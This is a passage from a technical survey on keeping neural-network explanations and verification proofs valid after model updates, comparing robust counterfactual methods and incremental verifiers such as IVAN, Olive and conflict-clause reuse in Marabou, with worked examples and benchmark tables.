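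Both methods need a value for δ. Jiang and colleagues suggest that an operator who fine-tunes a model on new data choose δ by measuring how far the parameters move. Their networks had two hidden layers of 6 to 20 neurons, and fine-tuning on a tenth of the new data moved the parameters by about 0.04 on HELOC, a dataset of home-equity credit applications, and 0.09 on another credit dataset.

Retraining from scratch can move the parameters arbitrarily far, so they treated δ as a setting to tune and chose the smallest value at which every counterfactual for a validation set stayed valid in a handful of retrained models. On HELOC this was 0.02, half the distance that fine-tuning produced. A small δ was enough because the test guards against the worst combination of changes, which retraining seldom produces. But a δ chosen this way no longer describes the models that the operator expects, so the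 proof does not explain why the counterfactuals survived retraining in practice.

The 2024 experiments, run on very small networks, compared these methods with an exact solver that looks only for the closest counterfactual. On HELOC, 22 percent of the closest counterfactuals were still valid after retraining. When the iterative algorithm used the same solver with δ = 0.02, all of its counterfactuals stayed valid, at 2.2 times the distance. With δ = 0.04, the distance was 3.5 times as large. RNCE also reached 100 percent, but at about 6 and 11 times the distance. Generating 20 counterfactuals took 1.2 seconds with the plain solver, 19 seconds with the iterative algorithm at the larger δ, and 11 minutes with RNCE.

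### What the probabilities range over

Marzari, Leofante and colleagues (2024) proved in *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* that computing this kind of robustness exactly is NP-complete, so they used sampling instead. Their method, APΔS, draws random parameter changes within the bound and tests the counterfactual on each resulting model. In a later comparison, Kostrzewa and Zięba ran it with 1,378 draws per test. If the counterfactual were valid for fewer than 99.5 percent of the models in the range, the chance that it would be valid for all 1,378 sampled models would be at most about 0.1 percent. A counterfactual that passes is therefore valid for at least 99.5 percent of the range, with 99.9 percent confidence.

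The worst cases are in the other 0.5 percent. In the running example, (0.6, 0.5, 0) is valid for every model up to a d of 0.19. At 0.2 some models reject it, but only about 1 in 14,000 if each parameter moves by an independent random amount, spread evenly over its interval. The share doesn't reach 0.5 percent until d is about 0.24, so the weaker guarantee extends the range of d by about a quarter. The gap is usually much wider in a network with thousands of parameters, because random changes tend to cancel. But actual updates aren't random. If the new data support stricter lending, training will push many parameters in whatever direction makes the model stricter.

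Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, object to measuring model change by parameter distance, because a model's parameters can change drastically while its decisions on realistic inputs hardly change. They define "naturally-occurring" change by the model's outputs instead. Under this definition, the new model M is random, and its expected output at every input equals the output of the current model m. M's output cannot change faster than a fixed rate γ as the input changes, and it varies little from one retraining to the next on inputs that resemble the data.

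They then score a counterfactual x by its Stability,

R(x) = the average over k points xᵢ of m(xᵢ) − γ‖x − xᵢ‖,

where the points come from a Gaussian distribution around x with variance σ². Stability is high if the current model is confident throughout the neighbourhood and not just at x. If γₘ is the rate limit for the current model, their theorem guarantees

M(x) ≥ R(x) − ε with probability at least 1 − exp(−kε² / (8(γ + γₘ)²σ²)).

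If R(x) − ε is at least 0.5, the new model will probably still approve x. When k = 1,000, σ² = 0.01, ε = 0.05 and both rates are 1, the chance of failure is at most 0.04 percent.

The theorem's guarantee looks very strong, but its strength depends on k, the number of sampled points, which the analyst can raise at will. Although the probability formally ranges over both the new model and the sampled points, drawing more points can't make future models behave better. The theorem covers new models through a side condition that, for any new model, the average gap between old and new outputs across the neighbourhood must stay below half of ε. A lender that tightens its criteria can break that condition, and it also breaks the assumption that outputs stay the same on average.

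Some such assumption is unavoidable. Hamman and colleagues show that, for any counterfactual, someone could design a model that agrees with the old one almost everywhere but rejects that point.

The rate γ is seldom known, so the program replaces γ‖x − xᵢ‖ with |m(x) − m(xᵢ)|, and the theorem doesn't cover that version. Even so, on HELOC, across 50 models retrained from different random starting points, 98.2 percent of the program's counterfactuals stayed valid, compared with 38.8 percent of the closest counterfactuals, though the program's were about two and a half times as far from the original input.

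*Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on Their Robustness to Model Change* (Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango, 2024) takes the most direct approach, which is to retrain the model many times and test the counterfactual on each version. The user of its method, BetaRCE, specifies the kind of change they expect, such as new random seeds, resampled training data or different layer sizes. BetaRCE trains k models with changes of that kind and counts those for which the counterfactual is still valid. It then uses the Beta distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about a proportion, to compute a lower bound on the share of all models changed in this way for which the counterfactual would be valid.

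With 32 models and 95 percent confidence, the bound is about 94 percent if the counterfactual works on all 32 and about 88 percent if it fails on one, so a target of 90 percent requires it to work on all of them. If the counterfactual misses the target, the program searches outwards from it until it finds one that meets the target.

BetaRCE's probability covers the models that could result from the retraining procedure the user described. This is close to what an operator wants to know, and the method works for any type of model, including one with a new architecture. However, the probability depends on the description being right. When Stępka and colleagues tested counterfactuals against a different kind of change from the one described, validity sometimes dropped, by up to 4 percentage points.

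A search that tries many candidates on the same 32 models can also select one that passed by luck. On HELOC with resampled data, counterfactuals with a 90 percent target stayed valid 88 percent of the time. Stępka and colleagues call this shortfall negligible and attribute it to the confidence level. Kostrzewa and Zięba guarded against lucky candidates in their runs of APΔS by drawing a fresh sample after each search. On wine-quality data, the search returned a counterfactual for 99.8 percent of requests, but only 78.0 percent passed certification on the fresh sample.

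### From one input to a region of inputs

The four methods above were designed for and tested on counterfactuals. A counterfactual is the easier case because it is a single input, so only the model varies. For a delta-robust sufficient explanation, the free features vary too.

The interval test would work here with little change. Jiang and colleagues fix every input at the counterfactual's value. If the free features instead become variables with their permitted ranges, the solver searches for the worst combination of input and model under the same constraints. For {a} in the running example, the result is 1 − 2d, as before.

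Jiang and colleagues propose, as future work, running a range of inputs through a fixed network to account for people who follow a recommendation only approximately. A sufficient explanation must hold across the range of inputs and the range of models together. Computing time is the likely obstacle, because finding a minimal explanation takes one query per feature, and the interval test already took noticeable time on networks with a few dozen neurons.

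The merged networks of Bassan and colleagues suggest another way. Their theorem that explanations carry over from the merged network to the original relies only on the original's output lying within the merged network's output intervals for every input in the region. If those intervals guarantee the decision, the explanation would also hold for an updated network whose outputs stay within them across the region, with no new search.

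A merged network would probably not cover most updates to the original, because its construction allows for change in only one place. To merge a group of neurons, the program deletes them and adds an interval to the next layer that contains anything they could have contributed. If an update changes only the weights leading into the deleted neurons, and those neurons' values stay within the recorded bounds, the merged network still covers the updated one. The remaining neurons keep their exact weights, so changing any of those can push the output outside the merged network's bounds.

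Deliberately covering updates would require turning the remaining weights into intervals too, as Jiang and colleagues do. A feature set sufficient for the resulting network would be sufficient for every model within δ. However, the search for a minimal explanation would need an extra step. Bassan and colleagues can dismiss a witness that fails on the original network. With a range of models, that witness might be genuine for another model, so the program would have to search the models too.

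The explanations would also grow, because wide intervals make it harder to leave features out. Bassan and colleagues measured the effect of a coarse cover on handwritten digits, without any allowance for updates. When they kept only 10 percent of the neurons, the average explanation had 507 of the 784 pixels, compared with 204 for the full method. Their theorem and experiments apply to one original network at a time. The tools for delta-robust sufficient explanations largely exist, but the tests so far are on counterfactuals.

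### Eight kinds of update

The main objection to proving anything for a range of parameters is that real updates may move the parameters outside it. Kostrzewa and Zięba tested this in September 2026. They trained five networks, each with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, on each of four tabular datasets. For every network they made 25 changed versions in each of eight families, or 1,000 per dataset. Each method produced its counterfactuals from the original network, without access to the changed models used to test them.

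Bounded parameter changes, the kind of model change that the proofs cover, altered the fewest test predictions, at 0.95 percent on average. Adding data altered 2.18 percent, a new random starting point 4.57 percent, a new architecture 4.69 percent and retraining on resampled data 4.9 percent.

The difference affected APΔS most. On the Breast Cancer dataset, 94 percent of its counterfactuals stayed valid under bounded parameter changes, but only 16 percent did under a new architecture and 11 percent under a new starting point. These results are consistent with its guarantee, which does not cover retraining. Kostrzewa and Zięba had set the permitted parameter change by measuring small incremental updates, which gave a value below 0.008 on that dataset. APΔS did much better on Wine Quality and HELOC, where the measured changes were four to seven times as large. The larger range may partly explain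 this, since it forces counterfactuals further from the decision boundary.

Widening the range to cover retraining did not work in a small trial. Kostrzewa and Zięba found that the parameter distance to networks trained from independent starting points was 0.62 to 0.71 on Breast Cancer and 0.89 to 0.96 on Diabetes, roughly 80 to 100 times the incremental figures. With these distances, APΔS found no counterfactuals. Much of the distance can be meaningless, because two networks with the same hidden neurons in a different order compute the same function but can be far apart when their parameters are compared one by one.

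RNCE's certificate covered parameter changes of at most 0.005, yet its counterfactuals stayed valid for 97.9 to 99.2 percent of the changed models, depending on the dataset, and for at least 95 percent in every family. Kostrzewa and Zięba attribute this high validity to their retraining procedures rather than to the certificate, and warn that retraining differently could invalidate many of the same counterfactuals.

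Their results for other methods help explain it. The table gives the share of counterfactuals that stayed valid, averaged over the eight families, followed by the distance from the original input. The distance is the average change per feature, in units of that feature's typical spread.

| Method | Breast Cancer | Diabetes | Wine Quality | HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APΔS | 58.5%, 0.69 | 83.5%, 0.28 | 95.7%, 0.24 | 94.7%, 0.36 |
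| Nearest training example | 94.8%, 1.55 | 85.9%, 1.20 | 82.0%, 0.72 | 83.1%, 0.86 |
| RNCE | 98.5%, 1.57 | 97.9%, 1.34 | 98.9%, 0.86 | 99.2%, 0.95 |
| BetaRCE | 97.0%, 1.86 | 99.3%, 1.13 | 97.1%, 0.53 | 97.8%, 0.92 |
| RobX, balanced setting | 99.9%, 1.92 | 100.0%, 1.36 | 99.9%, 0.80 | 100.0%, 0.96 |

Returning the nearest training example of the desired class, with no robustness test, keeps 82 to 95 percent of counterfactuals valid. RNCE starts from the same examples and rejects those that fail the interval test, which raises validity by 4 to 17 percentage points and makes the counterfactuals 1 to 19 percent more distant. Outside its proved range, the test is still useful as a filter that removes examples too near the decision boundary.

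RobX filters candidates even better, although it has no certificate for parameter changes. It samples random points around a candidate and checks whether the current model is confident about them. If the model isn't, RobX moves the candidate towards a stable training example.

Robustness puts the counterfactuals considerably farther from the original input in every case. RNCE's are between 2.3 and 4.8 times as far away as those of APΔS, which for a loan applicant could mean having to raise their income by several times as much. Whether the extra distance is worthwhile depends on how the model is updated. An operator who only fine-tunes in small steps can use the closer counterfactuals and check after each update how far the parameters have moved. A guarantee over a parameter range is of little use to an operator who retrains from scratch, and BetaRCE or RobX would help more.

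The benchmark includes no sufficient explanations, and RNCE's good results may not transfer to them. A search for counterfactuals can choose a point near real data, where retrained models tend to agree. A sufficient explanation has to hold for every permitted combination of the free features, many of which resemble nothing in the training data. When Hamman and colleagues retrained a model on a simple two-dimensional dataset from different starting points, the decision boundary moved a lot where data were sparse and little where they were dense.

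## Reusing the structure of an old proof on an updated model

When an updated model lies outside the range the operator proved in advance, the explanation needs a new proof. The operator can give the verifier a starting point from the old proof, either part of its conclusion or only its division of the problem into cases.

Carrying over a conclusion can save the most work, but every method that does this needs a theorem stating what the two models must have in common. Suppose the old proof showed that the decision is positive whenever the values in the network's third layer lie within certain intervals. If the update changed only the first three layers, this is still true, and the verifier only has to show that the new third layer's values stay within those intervals. If the update also changed the fourth layer, the old result no longer applies.

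Reusing the old cases needs no such theorem, because the verifier proves each case again with the new weights. Branch and bound splits on the phases of neurons, and every neuron is in one phase or the other whatever its weights, so the old cases still cover every input. If the new model is very different, the old cases may slow the verifier down, but they can't make it certify something false.

### How IVAN reuses cases

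IVAN, a program Ugare and colleagues published in 2023, uses a specification tree to record the splits a verifier makes on the original network. The root is the whole query. Each time the verifier splits a case on a neuron, the tree gains two branches, one for each phase of the neuron. The inner nodes are cases where the bounds were too loose to settle the query, and the leaves of a finished proof are the cases the verifier closed. The tree identifies neurons but contains no weights, so it can be applied to any network with the same architecture.

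Ugare and colleagues explain the method on a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and four ReLU neurons, r₁ to r₄. The property to prove is that the output plus 14 is never negative. For the whole query, the verifier's lower bound on this quantity is −7, which is too low, so it splits on r₁ and carries on from there. It finishes with four inner nodes and five leaves, having computed bounds nine times. An update then changes the weights, and the work needed for the new network depends on what IVAN reuses:

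| Method | Bound computations | New splits |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 9 | 4 |
| Plain reuse | 5 | 0 |
| Reordering | 5 | 2 |
| Full method | 3 | 0 |

Plain reuse starts at the five leaves of the old tree and computes new bounds for each. In the example, all five close. If one didn't, the verifier would split it further as usual. Plain reuse needs less computation because it skips the inner nodes, on the assumption that a case too hard to close in the old network is probably too hard in the new one. A tree of two-way splits always has one more leaf than it has inner nodes, so plain reuse can skip slightly less than half of the bound computations for a given tree, and reducing the work further requires a smaller tree.

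Reordering looks for one by learning which splits were worth making. Write LB(n) for the lower bound that the verifier computed at node n of the old tree. If the split on neuron r at node n produced the children n₁ and n₂, its improvement is

I(n, r) = min(LB(n₁) − LB(n), LB(n₂) − LB(n)).

The formula takes the smaller gain because the verifier has to close both children. IVAN averages I(n, r) over all the nodes where the verifier split on r, which gives an observed score H_obs(r). It then adjusts the verifier's own rule for choosing splits, which scores neuron r at node n as H(n, r), to

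α·H(n, r) + (1 − α)·(H_obs(r) − θ).

The setting α, between 0 and 1, determines how much the original rule counts, and a neuron's record lowers its score if the improvement is below θ. On one digit classifier, reordering gave no speedup with θ = 0, so demoting the poor splits seems to matter as much as promoting the good ones. In the small example, the order of preference changes from r₁, r₃, r₄, r₂ to r₄, r₃, r₂, r₁. With the new order, a search from scratch needs only two splits.

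Reordering conflicts with plain reuse, because a search that starts from the old leaves has already made the old splits. IVAN therefore prunes the old tree, removing every split whose improvement was no more than θ, such as the one on r₁ at the root. Each removal leaves two subtrees where only one can fit. IVAN keeps the subtree under the child whose bound was closer to the parent's, since its later splits are more likely to suit the parent, and discards the other. The pruned tree in the example has three leaves, all of which close on the updated network.

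Pruning doesn't affect soundness, because each remaining inner node still has a branch for each phase of its neuron, so the leaves cover every case. Ugare and colleagues prove that every property IVAN certifies is true, and that IVAN eventually certifies every true property.

### How large an update the old tree can take

For one kind of update, Ugare and colleagues also prove that the old tree will be enough. The update may change only the weights of the last layer, as often happens in fine-tuning. The property has the form C·Y ≥ 0, where Y is the list of outputs and C is a list of fixed coefficients. Let LB be the lowest value of C·Y that the verifier's bounds allow in any leaf, and let η be the greatest length, as a vector, that they allow for the values entering the last layer. If the size δ of the weight change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) satisfies

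δ ≤ |LB| / (‖C‖·η),

then the tree proves the property for the updated network exactly when it proves it for the original. The reason is that a weight change of size δ can move C·Y by at most ‖C‖·δ·η, which isn't enough to carry the bound across zero.

The earlier network with the score 1.5 − ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) shows both directions. After a split on the first neuron, interval arithmetic gives a score of at least 0.5 in each case. One neuron is then 0 and the other is at most 1, so η = 1, and any change of less than 0.5 to the two output weights leaves the score positive. Without the split, the intervals allow both neurons to be 1, so the lower bound is −0.5 and η is √2. The split is therefore still needed after any change smaller than 0.5/√2, or about 0.35. For these updates, a verifier that starts from scratch makes the same split and ends with the same tree.

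The theorem covers only plain reuse. Ugare and colleagues include pruned trees and changes to earlier layers in their experiments, but leave extending the theorem to these cases for future work.

### Where the speedups come from

Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on networks whose weights they had rounded to 16 or 8 bits. For image classifiers, they checked robustness, meaning that the predicted class stays the same when each pixel changes by up to a small amount. On average (geometric mean), IVAN was 2.4 times as fast on these classifiers as the same verifier starting from scratch, and 3.8 times as fast on ACAS-XU, a set of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance. The table gives the speedup in total time for the five image classifiers, which have between 512 and 9,508 neurons.

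| Network | Reuse, 16-bit | Reordering, 16-bit | Full, 16-bit | Reuse, 8-bit | Reordering, 8-bit | Full, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 2.51 | 2.71 | 4.43 | 1.07 | 1.64 | 2.02 |
| Digits, convolutional | 1.62 | 2.15 | 3.09 | 1.27 | 1.34 | 1.71 |
| Objects, convolutional | 1.02 | 1.57 | 2.52 | 1.08 | 1.53 | 1.78 |
| Objects, wide | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.87 | 0.75 | 1.62 | 1.53 |
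| Objects, deep | 1.64 | 2.29 | 3.21 | 1.15 | 1.13 | 1.25 |

Rounding to 8 bits changes the weights more, and the full method gains less on every network. Plain reuse is the weaker technique in nine of the ten comparisons, as its ceiling of about one half suggests. Its result of 2.51 on the first network is above that ceiling, probably because it also saves the time spent choosing splits, and because the old tree can be better than the one the verifier would build from scratch.

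Individual speedups vary widely around the averages. Easy queries gain nothing or become slightly slower, but they take little time anyway. On the fully connected network at 16 bits, the 83 queries with almost no speedup took IVAN 16 seconds altogether. One hard query took 76 seconds from scratch and 1.7 seconds with IVAN, the maximum speedup of 43 times. Pruning had cut that query's tree from 345 nodes to 28. Across the image classifiers, IVAN also solved 13 queries on which the ordinary verifier ran out of time.

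The gains disappear when the weights change too much. Ugare and colleagues changed every weight at random by up to 2, 5 or 10 percent. At 2 percent, IVAN was between 1.3 and 2 times as fast as a fresh start. At 10 percent, it was slower on four of the five networks and took almost twice as long on one of them. IVAN therefore suits compression and light fine-tuning. It would presumably not help after retraining from a new random starting point, since a neuron in the new network would then have no connection to the neuron in the same position in the old one.

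In the ACAS-XU tests, the verifier splits the range of an input in half instead of splitting on a neuron, so the tree contains no neurons. Such a tree covers the inputs of any model that takes the same features, even one with a different architecture. Ugare and colleagues kept the architecture fixed, so whether reusing an old tree would save time after an architecture change is an open question. Input splitting becomes impractical for images with thousands of pixels, but it might suit a credit model with a few features.

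### Olive and the search for counterexamples

IVAN has no rule for which of the stored cases to try first. *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds one. Its program, Olive, starts with the cases most likely to contain a counterexample, because a single genuine counterexample settles the query.

Olive estimates this likelihood from each case's depth and lower bound in the old tree. A deep case has many neurons with known phases, so its bounds are tighter and an apparent violation is more likely to be real. The lower bound shows how close the old network came to violating the property in that case. In a small example where the updated network violates the property, Olive finds the counterexample in the first case it tries, while IVAN finds it in the third.

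The old tree can also direct the search to the wrong branch. Olive's greedy version always follows the branch that looks most likely to contain a counterexample. For another update in the same example, the counterexample is in a neighbouring branch, and the greedy version needs six bound computations to find it. A balanced version, which sometimes tries branches that look less promising, needs four. It chooses branches using a rule from the theory of bandit problems (repeated choices between options with uncertain rewards).

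Zhang and colleagues pruned or rounded the weights of five networks to make 15 updated ones, and tested Olive on 1,445 robustness queries about digits and CIFAR-10 images. Olive was clearly faster than IVAN when the property failed and about as fast when it held. This is expected because proving a property means closing every case, and the order doesn't change how many there are.

Later work has moved in other directions. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) applies the idea of ordering to verification from scratch, with no old tree to learn from. *Utilization of Activation Property for Efficient Incremental Neural Network Verification*, a research project at the South Korean university POSTECH, is based on the view that existing methods still leave much of the earlier proof's information unused.

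### Conditions for keeping the conclusion

Cheng and Yan, whose work on automated driving predates IVAN, aim to avoid repeating the whole proof. They assume that the old proof provides a set Sᵢ for each layer i, usually a list of intervals, that is certain to contain the layer's values. The old proof showed that each layer maps the values in Sᵢ into Sᵢ₊₁ and that the last set contains only safe outputs.

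If the network stays the same and the input range grows, the verifier only needs to show that the first two layers map the wider range into S₂. The rest of the network hasn't changed, so every value in S₂ still leads to a safe output. As in the earlier example where the bound of 12 still held, an exact solver can often show this when interval arithmetic can't. If some values fall outside S₂, the verifier can compute new, larger sets one layer at a time and stop as soon as one of them fits inside an old set.

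Another condition ignores the inner layers and uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit ℓ on how fast the output can change as the input changes. If every new input lies within a distance κ of an old one, the new outputs lie within ℓκ of the old ones. In Cheng and Yan's example, two inputs range from 1 to 2, and the wider range adds 0.01 at each end, so κ is at most 0.02. With ℓ = 100, the outputs can move by at most 2. The old proof put them between 1 and 8, so they now lie between −1 and 10, which is within the safe range of −10 to 10. The check takes almost no computation, but with ℓ this large it works only for small changes. Widening the range by 0.1 at each end would allow the outputs to move by more than 14, and the condition would fail.

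After fine-tuning, the verifier has to check again that every layer maps Sᵢ into Sᵢ₊₁, starting from the input range and ending in safe outputs. This splits one large problem into several small ones, which different computers can solve at the same time. Each check can also cover several layers. For a six-layer network, the verifier might keep only S₂ and S₄ and solve three two-layer problems, which are harder but less likely to fail because of loose bounds. The old sets serve much as IVAN's cases do, as a plan whose steps the verifier must prove again, although Cheng and Yan present this as reuse of the old proof.

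Their last condition does preserve the full conclusion. Suppose the old proof was about a smaller network whose outputs cover those of the original, as in the merged networks of Bassan and colleagues. If the smaller network's outputs also cover those of the updated network, the old proof establishes that the updated network is safe too.

A failed check doesn't refute the property. When a single layer's check fails, Cheng and Yan enlarge that layer's set and compute the effect on the following layers until the result fits inside a later layer's set. In the worst case, the result never fits, and the verifier has to repeat the whole proof.

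The experiment used a one-tenth-scale model car that steers by camera. The proofs covered only the layers after the convolutional part of the network, because the tools available in 2020 couldn't handle the rest. For four networks, rechecking a wider input range took 0.2 to 5 percent of the original proof time. Rechecking after fine-tuning took 4 to 9 percent for three of them and 38 percent for the fourth, counting only the slowest of the parallel checks. The property held in every test, so the experiment doesn't show how often the conditions fail or how much time a failure would add.

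### Checking before every use

Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, combine both kinds of reuse. They consider systems whose inputs or weights change slightly at every time step, such as a robot that adapts to the person beside it, and want a proof at each step before the system uses the network's output.

Their small example has one input, and the output must stay between −2 and 12. For inputs from −5 to 3, interval arithmetic bounds the output between 0 and 13, which is too wide to prove this. Splitting the range at −1 gives bounds of 2 to 10 for the lower part and 0 to 5 for the upper part, so the property holds. Suppose the input range is then extended down to −6. The upper part hasn't changed, so its result still holds. In the lower part, every new input is at most 1 away from an old one, and this network's output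 changes at most twice as fast as its input, so the output stays between 0 and 12. This proves the property for the larger range without rerunning interval arithmetic.

For weight updates, Wei and Liu keep the old splits and replace each weight with an interval, as Jiang and colleagues later did for counterfactuals. The old result remains valid while the weights stay inside their intervals. When a weight leaves its interval, the program builds new intervals around the current weights, which it can do in the background. If only the last layer changes, the program also keeps the bounds for all the earlier layers.

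The main test used a network with 100 neurons in each hidden layer that predicts a person's movements from nine numbers. The average verification time fell as follows:

| What changes | From scratch | Old splits kept | All suitable methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input range | 11.2 s | 2.4 s | 1.0 s |
| All weights | 11.6 s | 3.9 s | 0.43 s |
| Last layer only | 11.4 s | 3.9 s | 0.12 s |

These times are for partial proofs. Wei and Liu measure the share of sampled inputs that lie in the part of the range the verifier has proved. When all the weights changed, this share was 93.7 percent when verifying from scratch and 93.1 percent with the fast methods. The loss is small, but a sufficiency claim would need 100 percent with either approach, because a witness could be in the unproved part.

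They also tried the methods on an image that grew darker at each step. Keeping the old splits reduced the time for a moving input range from 64 seconds to 37. The shortcuts that rely on an earlier safe result didn't help there, because the classifier wasn't robust enough for the verifier to have one.

### Incremental logic solvers

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which decide whether a set of logical and arithmetical constraints can all be true together, have an incremental mode. Solvers such as Z3 and cvc5 keep facts they derive on one problem for later, similar problems. Ugare and colleagues point out that this works only when someone adds or deletes constraints. Adding a constraint leaves all the derived facts true, but updating a network changes the numbers inside constraints, which amounts to deleting each altered constraint and adding another. If the update changes nearly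 every weight, the solver can reuse few of the derived facts. Yang and colleagues' incremental SMT algorithm instead reuses the old search, going back through the solving procedure to check whether its proofs are still valid for the modified network.

Ugare and colleagues also tried a "warm start" in Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, so that it began from a good solution to the earlier problem. The speedup was insignificant. A good starting solution probably helps little when the task is to prove that no solution exists.

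### From robustness to sufficiency

The experiments with these programs concern robustness and limits on a network's outputs. None involves proving an explanation again after updating the model, so any claim about how well the methods would do this is an inference from how they work.

IVAN's soundness guarantee should carry over unchanged to sufficiency claims, because a sufficiency claim is also a verification query and the guarantee doesn't depend on the shape of the input region. The search for a minimal explanation also produces the right tree to store. Its last successful query frees every feature outside the final explanation, so the tree from that query proves sufficiency.

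After an update, an operator could then proceed like this:

1. Run the new model on the original input and on the stored witnesses.
2. Start IVAN from the stored tree to prove sufficiency again.
3. If IVAN finds a counterexample, fix a feature in which it differs from the original input and try again with the same tree.
4. If a stored witness no longer works, search for a new one.

In the best case, this takes one incremental proof and a few hundred runs of the model, whereas a fresh search on a digit image would need 784 queries. In the running example, the update that lowers the weight of a to 2.8 leads to step 3. The counterexample (1, 0, 0) differs from the input (1, 1, 0) only in b, and fixing b gives the correct new explanation, {a, b}. With more features, the repaired set may contain some that are no longer needed, and the operator would have to test for them. Olive looks better suited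 than IVAN to step 4, because finding a witness means finding a counterexample.

Explanations are likely to be harder to verify than the robustness queries in the tests because their regions can be much larger. On the fully connected digit network, Ugare and colleagues let each pixel move by 0.02 in either direction. A pixel that an explanation frees can take any value from 0 to 1, a range 25 times as wide. Larger regions make the bounds looser and the trees deeper. IVAN helps most on deep trees, but only if the original proof finished. Explanations that limit the free pixels to a small radius avoid this problem, since their regions are no larger than those of ordinary robustness queries.

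Even in small regions, a search for a minimal explanation uses up the margin that protects a proof against updates, because it frees features until it can't free any more. We can apply Ugare and colleagues' theorem to the score 4a + 2b + c − 3 by treating the score as the last layer of a network. With all three features fixed, the score is 3 and the theorem allows a weight change of about 2.1. With only a fixed, the lowest score is 1 and the theorem allows a change of about 0.58. That covers the earlier update of 0.5, which left {a} sufficient, but not the update of 1.2, which didn't. An operator who expects frequent updates could stop freeing features while some margin remains and accept a larger explanation.

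Two existing lines of work come close to the missing test. FaVeX, a program by De Palma and colleagues for computing explanations, reuses earlier case divisions, but only between successive queries about one unchanged network. An earlier method by Ugare and others, from 2022, uses templates to transfer proofs between networks, including proofs of resistance to patches. A patch property lets the pixels in a small area change while the others stay fixed, so it amounts to a claim that the pixels outside the patch are sufficient. However, that method relies on incomplete verifiers, and explanations usually allow changes to far more of the image than a small patch.

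## Reusing partial results across related questions

A search for a minimal explanation can involve hundreds of queries about one model and one input. Most verifiers start each query from scratch, although much of what they derive for one query is also true for the next. They might derive that certain neurons can't be active together, or that any values within certain intervals at the third layer lead to the wanted class. A verifier that records such facts can skip some work in later queries, as long as the conditions under which it proved them still hold.

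### Conflict clauses

Branch and bound closes a branch when no input that puts the neurons in the phases chosen so far can produce an unwanted output. Elsaleh and colleagues record the phases that led to each closed branch as a conflict clause and keep the clause for later queries.

For example, a verifier might check whether the small network with the score 1.5 − ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) can score 0 or less when t is between −2 and 1. It splits on the first neuron. If that neuron is active, t lies between 0 and 1 and the score is at least 0.5, so the verifier closes the branch and records "first neuron active" as a conflict clause. If the neuron is inactive, the verifier finds t = −2, which has a score of −0.5, and returns SAT. If the next query narrows the range to between −1 and 1, the conflict clause still holds, so the verifier only has to examine the inactive branch. The score there is now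 at least 0.5, so the result is UNSAT.

Elsaleh and colleagues call a query a refinement of an earlier one if both are about the same network, the new input region X₂ lies inside the old region X₁, and the new unwanted region Y₂ lies inside the old Y₁. They prove by contradiction that every conflict clause of a query also holds for its refinements:

1. Suppose the narrower query had a solution that matches the recorded combination. This would be an input x in X₂ that puts the neurons in the recorded phases and has an output in Y₂.
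2. Because X₁ contains X₂, x is also a permitted input of the wider query.
3. Because the network is the same, x puts the neurons in the same phases and produces the same output in the wider query. That output is in Y₂ and therefore also in Y₁.
4. So x would solve the wider query with the recorded combination, which the verifier has already proved impossible.

If the weights changed between the two queries, the argument would fail at step 3. The old network might put the neurons in different phases at x or give x a harmless output, and either would remove the contradiction.

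Suppose an update to the small network changes the first neuron's weight in the score from −1 to −1.6. At t = 1 the score is now −0.1, so the active branch contains a counterexample. A verifier that relied on the old conflict clause would skip this branch, find no counterexample in the other and certify a false claim. After a weight update, a verifier can at most use old conflict clauses to choose which cases to prove again, as IVAN does with its stored cases.

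Conflict clauses remain valid under some changes of conditions. An operator who narrows the allowed range or fixes more features can keep all of them. If the operator widens the range, the clauses may no longer hold, because the new inputs may include one that matches a combination they rule out.

During a search, a separate logic solver compares the stored clauses with the phases chosen so far. If a branch contains every phase recorded in a clause, the verifier closes that branch immediately. If it contains all but one, the remaining neuron must be in the opposite phase to the one recorded, which tightens the bounds. Elsaleh and colleagues added this to Marabou, an existing verifier.

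The clauses can be longer than necessary because the program records every phase chosen on the way to a closed branch, including any that did not help close it. A clause with ten phases excludes one in 1,024 of the possible combinations for those neurons. If only three mattered, a clause with just those three would exclude one in eight. Elsaleh and colleagues leave shortening the clauses to future work because it requires extra analysis.

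### Chains of narrowing queries

Elsaleh and colleagues tested conflict reuse on three tasks. In the table, an "effect" is a branch that the stored clauses closed or a phase they determined. All figures are averages.

| Task | Time without reuse | Time with reuse | Speedup | Clauses recorded | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness radius | 315.6 s | 233.5 s | 1.35 | 107.4 | 8.2 |
| Input splitting | 84.1 s | 43.9 s | 1.92 | 7.9 | 1.7 |
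| Explanations | – | – | – | 92.1 | 2.3 |

The robustness radius is the largest distance within which no change to the input alters the predicted class. The program searches for this radius by trying one value, then a smaller one if the verifier finds a counterexample or a larger one if the verifier proves the class stable. Each query can use the clauses from every earlier query with a larger radius. On 1,000 digit images, the program determined the radius within the time limit for 185 with reuse and 160 without.

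Input splitting benefited more from reuse, with far fewer clauses. The queries came from a project to prove that a neural network can dock a spacecraft safely. When a query timed out, the program cut the input range in half and queried each half separately. Each half lies inside the range it came from, so its query can reuse all the clauses recorded for that range and for any larger ranges split earlier. Of the 680 queries, 189 needed no splitting. The verifier solved all of the other 491 when it reused clauses, but the ordinary verifier timed out on two of them.

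The search for an explanation produces fewer such chains. Elsaleh and colleagues free features in groups. Suppose the search tries to free features 1 to 4 together and the verifier finds a witness or times out. The next query frees only features 1 and 2, so its region is smaller and the clauses carry over. If the verifier then proves that features 1 and 2 can vary, they stay free while the search tries others, such as 5 and 6. The new region contains inputs that the first query didn't cover, so the clauses from that query no longer apply.

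The basic search, which frees one feature at a time, would gain nothing from conflict clauses. Each query frees a feature that no earlier query freed, so its region never lies inside an earlier query's region. Inheriting clauses from a query that ended in UNSAT doesn't help either, because any narrower query is also UNSAT and doesn't need to be run through the verifier.

### The explanation experiment

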